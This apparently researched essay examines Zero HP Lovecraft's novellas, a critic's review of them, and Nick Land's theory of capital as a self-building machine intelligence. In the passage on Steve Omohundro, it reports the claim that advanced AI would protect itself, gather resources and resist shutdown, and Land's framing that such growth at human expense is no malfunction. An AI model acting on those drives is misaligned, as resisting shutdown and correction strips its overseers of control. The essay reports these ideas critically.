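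Tarnmoor calls this a Hobbesian bargain, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people submit to a ruler for their own safety. He concludes that the novella's world contains no loyalty, only self-interest, power and violence. The battle alone wouldn't prove that, since men who don't need loyalty may still feel it, but he says later events confirm that these men have none. The men also consent before the fighting starts, and the implant makes them stay if they change their minds at the wall.

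According to Tarnmoor, the plot follows Borges's "The Dead Man" point by point. In that story a young tough joins a gang of smugglers, gradually takes over the chief's authority, his horse and his woman, and realises just before he is shot that the gang let him have them because they already considered him dead. Someone probably allowed Branch's success too. Tarnmoor notes that the writer has linked his method to another Borges story, "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", whose hero tries to write passages identical to Cervantes's without copying them.

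He also fits the shared pattern least well. He seems to die through gang politics rather than go mad at the sight of an abyss, and the closing thoughts belong to Romero, a minor character who let him believe his end was fate. It is also hard to find an AI to blame. A demon leaps from implant to implant, but the state, the gangs and whoever is making money hold the rest of the control Tarnmoor describes.

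The emojis beside the English show "authority" as a crown and a light bulb, and "sacrifice" as a knife, a sheep and drops of blood. Tarnmoor finds some of them witty but says that together they make a text that a reader must either submit to or struggle against. Zero HP Lovecraft told Countere that he had hardly used emojis before and considered them "a low-level form of expression". He compared the experiment to classical composers borrowing folk tunes and bar songs, and admitted that nobody could fully follow him when he strung three or four emojis together. The emojis stop in the last scene, as Romero asks himself whether he is guilty. Tarnmoor glimpses some authority above self-interest there, though he can't tell whether Romero has a conscience or is flattering himself.

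### What the stories leave out

Tarnmoor admires the novellas but doubts that their author can go much further without changing. He wants "a positive vision of the human being", one that takes digital life seriously but could still inspire loyalty and self-sacrifice. In an essay for The American Mind, Zero HP Lovecraft had written of founding a church that "will not resemble the churches of old". Tarnmoor doubts that anyone would die for such a church. A follower might sacrifice an online account, but he could open a new one the next day. Christianity has martyrs, which shows that people can believe in it enough to die for it.

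The writer has not replied directly, but Tarnmoor quotes an earlier line of his, that people must keep their humanity in a technological society and that "to some degree, that means embracing horror". After the review appeared, he told Countere that he grew up Protestant and still reads the Bible but no longer goes to church, and that most Christians probably wouldn't recognise his views as Christian. He called Christianity a heritage "of inestimable worth" even for people who don't believe it, but said it had lost the culture war and should reconsider what is essential. This explains why he might not accept Tarnmoor's advice, but it doesn't describe the kind of person he would like the stories to make room for.

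A horror story doesn't need to include such a person, and Tarnmoor himself says that a horror writer doesn't have to think his nightmare is the whole truth. But "God-Shaped Hole" comes close to attacking the idea of a new religion. Its preacher, Azathoth, is a heap of mouths who eats the woman who believes him. His sermon is called "Industrial Sexuality and its Future", after the manifesto of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. In it he blames the sexual revolution for ruining humanity and promises to restore the difference between men and women. Much of this could come from a reactionary account on X.

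## Capital as an inhuman mind, and what the writer has said about AI

In all three novellas, people end up under something's control, but it is hard to say who is in charge. For "The Gig Economy", Tarnmoor suggests an answer from Nick Land's philosophy, which treats markets and technology as a mind that nobody designed.

### How Land's machine builds itself

Land's argument starts with feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm so that the temperature stays about the same. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land applied positive feedback to modern history. In his account, trade pays for industry, industry makes more things to trade, and both keep growing. This loop has no purpose except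 growth, and he called mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

Human hosts might refuse to cooperate, depending on what they want. Land had addressed this problem in "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He thought "greed" was an obsolete idea because it treats the pursuit of profit as a personal failing. A financier trying to double $10 billion can hardly need the money, and Land saw the effort as closer to an addiction. In his account, money spreads from host to host like a virus and changes what each host wants.

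He then borrowed a theory about the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves. In his account, parts of DNA formed with the clay's help, and the new molecules eventually became able to reproduce without it. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a similar change was under way in his own time. Land expected machines to replace living things as DNA had replaced the clay, with people keeping the machines running until the machines could do it themselves.

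In the strangest part of the theory, Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources, which means from people. He seems to mean this as more than a colourful description of hyperstition, in which people's expectations of a future help bring it about. In the interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025), Sobchak asked him about the spirits in the Warwick group's writings, and he said they weren't metaphors and were roughly "time-traveling AIs from the future". Nothing in known physics would let a machine travel back in time, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

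According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land also draws on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and improve their own thinking, whatever their final goals. AI safety researchers treat these drives as a danger, because a system with a harmless goal could still resist a shutdown. Land compares them to Nietzsche's will to power. An intelligence that exists only to grow isn't malfunctioning when it grows at human expense.

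Calling all this a mind is hard to justify. Epidemics and bank runs also feed on themselves, and they stop when they run out of people to infect or deposits to withdraw. Governments interrupt economic growth too, sometimes on purpose. Land counts such interruptions as delays, which makes his theory hard to test, because he can treat growth as confirmation without counting a slump as evidence against it.

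e-flux's *Escape Velocities* raised a more practical objection, that capitalism had delivered slightly better consumer gadgets instead of Land's runaway innovation. That has aged badly. By 2025, the construction of AI infrastructure accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of The New Yorker's profile of Land.

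### Land in "The Gig Economy"

Tarnmoor draws on Land in a footnote to explain the babble of people who have heard the song. The babble reminds him of *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel of puns and merged words. Joyce based much of its structure on the work of Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that societies repeat a cycle of ages, and the novel's last sentence runs on into its first. Tarnmoor thinks the babble follows Land's path instead, towards a machine that is still assembling itself. If so, it could be an early form of whatever replaces human language. Zero HP Lovecraft told Countere that he isn't a Joyce enthusiast, though he was answering a question about "Don't Make Me Think".

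Land's account of money fits the song even better than it fits the babble. He wrote in 1993 that money copies itself through people and reprograms their desires, and the song does both. His ideas also make the ancient codex less puzzling. d'Ancona quotes him as saying that our shared culture has already been "meticulously edited by intelligences that we are yet to fully encounter". A machine that could edit the past could get into an old book. Land's remark came long after the story, so it can't have been a source.

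The story does contain signs that its writer knew this tradition. Its narrator pretends to read Deleuze and Guattari, whose advice to "accelerate the process" Land regards as already containing all of accelerationism. The last line, "The only way out is through!", resembles Land's statement a year earlier that "the only way forward is through". But Robert Frost wrote "the best way out is always through" in 1914, and people have repeated versions of it since. The narrator is probably mad by this point, so the line could be making fun of accelerationists.

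### Egregores and trained systems

An egregore also has no designer, but it doesn't require a superintelligence at the end of history. Private tutoring shows how one might work. Each family pays for lessons to put its child ahead of the others. Once every family does this, the children's ranking hardly changes, but the parents have less money and the children less sleep. A family that stops on its own puts its child at a disadvantage. From outside, the system can look as if it wants more tutoring, although only the parents want anything.

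An AI system with a trained goal is easier to locate. Its developers score its behaviour and adjust the numbers inside it until the scores improve. Researchers can then compare what the developers wanted, what they rewarded and what the system does, so they can explain what they mean when they call it misaligned. The company that owns the computers can also retrain the system or turn it off. Nobody can do this to the tutoring race, which ends only if enough families stop together. Tarnmoor raises a similar problem about reforming a whole civilization. He writes in Athwart that programmers usually begin by turning a faulty system off and on again, but that nobody stands outside civilization to "throw the switch".

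Both kinds of control appear in the novellas. Galatea is a trained system, and its company shuts it down, at least for a while. The smart-drug trade in "Don't Make Me Think" is more like an egregore, since it could keep the authorities in power without anyone planning it.

Zero HP Lovecraft doesn't use the word "egregore" in the Countere interview, nor does Tarnmoor in his review. Zero HP Lovecraft may have used it elsewhere, but these sources give no reason to treat it as his own theory of the stories.

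### The bio-capital argument

The writer's fullest known statement about AI is in the undated Countere interview. The interviewer quotes Tarnmoor's review and describes the NFT edition as recent, so the interview took place after 10 November 2021. It was probably within a year of that date, because neither man mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

When asked how technology was affecting society, he replied that an "accelerationist question" came first. He said that building and maintaining a moon rocket or an AI takes intelligent people who can cooperate on a difficult goal. He calls this bio-capital, and he thinks industrial societies are using it up because the people who build technology "aren't passing their intelligence genes to future generations". His example was Singapore, which he described as full of advanced technology and highly intelligent people who don't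 have children, and he said middle-class Americans were going the same way.

He then asked whether enough human capital was left for a "techno-capital takeoff", in which technology replaces people and keeps developing without them. He didn't answer directly, but said that all the AI he had encountered was "terrible and not close to human performance", and that it would take a paradigm shift before anyone really had to worry about technology phasing humans out.

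This is a problem for Land's theory on its own terms. If the machine has to build itself out of people, it could run out of them before it is finished. Land considered this in "IQ Shredders", a 2014 post on his blog, and credited the argument to another blogger, Spandrell. He suggested that the hard-line capitalist response would be to turn human intelligence into machine intelligence as fast as possible. Zero HP Lovecraft didn't recommend that to Countere, but the worry seems to have stayed with him. Reletter records that his newsletter has a motto about industry spending more and more of its surplus on "masking bio-social deterioration".

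His answer was about whether machines could replace people. He didn't discuss what goals the machines would have or whether anyone could control them, which are the main questions in AI safety.

### Would the takeoff stall?

He is right about the low birth rates. Singapore has had fewer than one child per woman since 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. His claim about genes is much more doubtful, and eugenicists have made similar predictions for about a century. In 1937 the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted that British intelligence would decline because people with low test scores had larger families. When he repeated his tests on ten-year-olds in Leicester in 1949, the average score had gone up slightly.

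Some evidence points to a slow genetic change. Twin studies in rich countries usually attribute at least half of the variation in adults' test scores to genetic differences. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), the geneticist Augustine Kong and colleagues studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the variants linked to longer schooling had fewer children, and the variants became slightly rarer. The team's higher estimate was a loss of about 0.3 IQ points per decade.

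Measured scores rose by roughly three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, ten times as fast and in the other direction. They have since fallen in some places, but Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found both the rise and the fall even between brothers in the same Norwegian families. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which people become parents can't explain the difference. Higher intelligence isn't always linked to smaller families either. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, found that men with higher scores had more children.

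Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Even at the higher Icelandic estimate, a population would take more than thirty years to lose one point. The babies people didn't have in 2022 wouldn't have worked on AI before the 2040s. For the takeoff to stall in the way he described, the shortage of skilled people would have to come before machines could do their jobs.

AI systems are already doing some of those jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it has doubled every few months since then. The leading AI companies also use models to write much of their code.

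Coding is a large part of building AI, so the premise that only people can build it no longer holds. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and people still build the chip factories and power stations, which a shortage of engineers could delay.

The writer's verdict of "terrible" was harsh but defensible at the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known language model, could write a fluent page and then drift off topic. It is less clear that AI needed a paradigm shift. Current models still use the same family of neural networks, though companies now train them much more heavily by trial and error.

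### After ChatGPT

Research for this report turned up no traceable, dated statement by Zero HP Lovecraft from 2023 to 2026 about language models, alignment, AI safety or AI risk. He may well have said something on X, but his current view is undocumented, so it would be unfair to present "terrible" as his opinion of today's systems.

His other known essays and interviews don't fill the gap. The notes to a 2019 podcast interview with Both/And list "the unknowability of our own values" and culture as software among the topics, but don't mention AI. Alignment researchers also worry about unknowable values, because it is hard to give a machine goals that nobody can state. The lines Tarnmoor quotes from the essay in The American Mind are about founding a religion.

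"The Pipes of Heaven", the newsletter issue before the letter to Harris voters, opens with an exchange from the Taoist classic *Zhuangzi*. A student who has heard about the sounds of wind in hollows and of people playing pipes asks about the pipes of Heaven. In the original, his teacher replies by asking who blows them. The opening doesn't mention markets or machines, though the question would suit an essay about either as something nobody controls.

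### A defender of markets who writes about their victims

Zero HP Lovecraft told Countere that he doesn't care for people who oppose markets, yet markets cause much of the harm in his fiction. Tarnmoor calls his views on money fatalistic. As Tarnmoor reads him, the market contains more knowledge than any person has, so people may streamline it but mustn't interfere with it. Tarnmoor thinks he is a programmer by profession and guesses that he sees market competition as an algorithm for finding the most efficient price, much as natural selection finds the fittest species.

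Someone could believe all of this and still write "The Gig Economy". The market in that story is very good at finding a person who will do a strange job for a small fee, but it takes no account of what the job will do to him. Cosmic horror is usually about that kind of indifference, so a writer can respect the market's abilities and still be frightened of it.

The harder conflict is within his politics, because he wants to restore old things, including a religion with men who "resemble the men of old", but he also defends the market, which Land expects to dissolve them. In *Fanged Noumena*, Land dismisses people who set community, tribe, custom or belief against the market as "flailing ineffectively". The writer's own example of a society that is failing to reproduce itself fits Land's view, since he chose Singapore, one of the most market-friendly places in the world.

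His remark about "embracing horror" is a partial answer. He didn't say how much horror people need, but he at least wants their humanity to survive. Land doesn't seem to share that aim. He told Sobchak that the only agency people have left is "alignment", by which he meant cooperating with the process rather than resisting it. In AI safety, the word means getting machines to do what people intend.

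At a party in San Francisco in early 2026, the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could be directed towards human ends. According to Kritik Bakis, he predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". The narrator of "The Gig Economy" undergoes a similar change when money and data start to feel like part of his body. Zero HP Lovecraft built a horror story around that change, which suggests that he doesn't consider it harmless.
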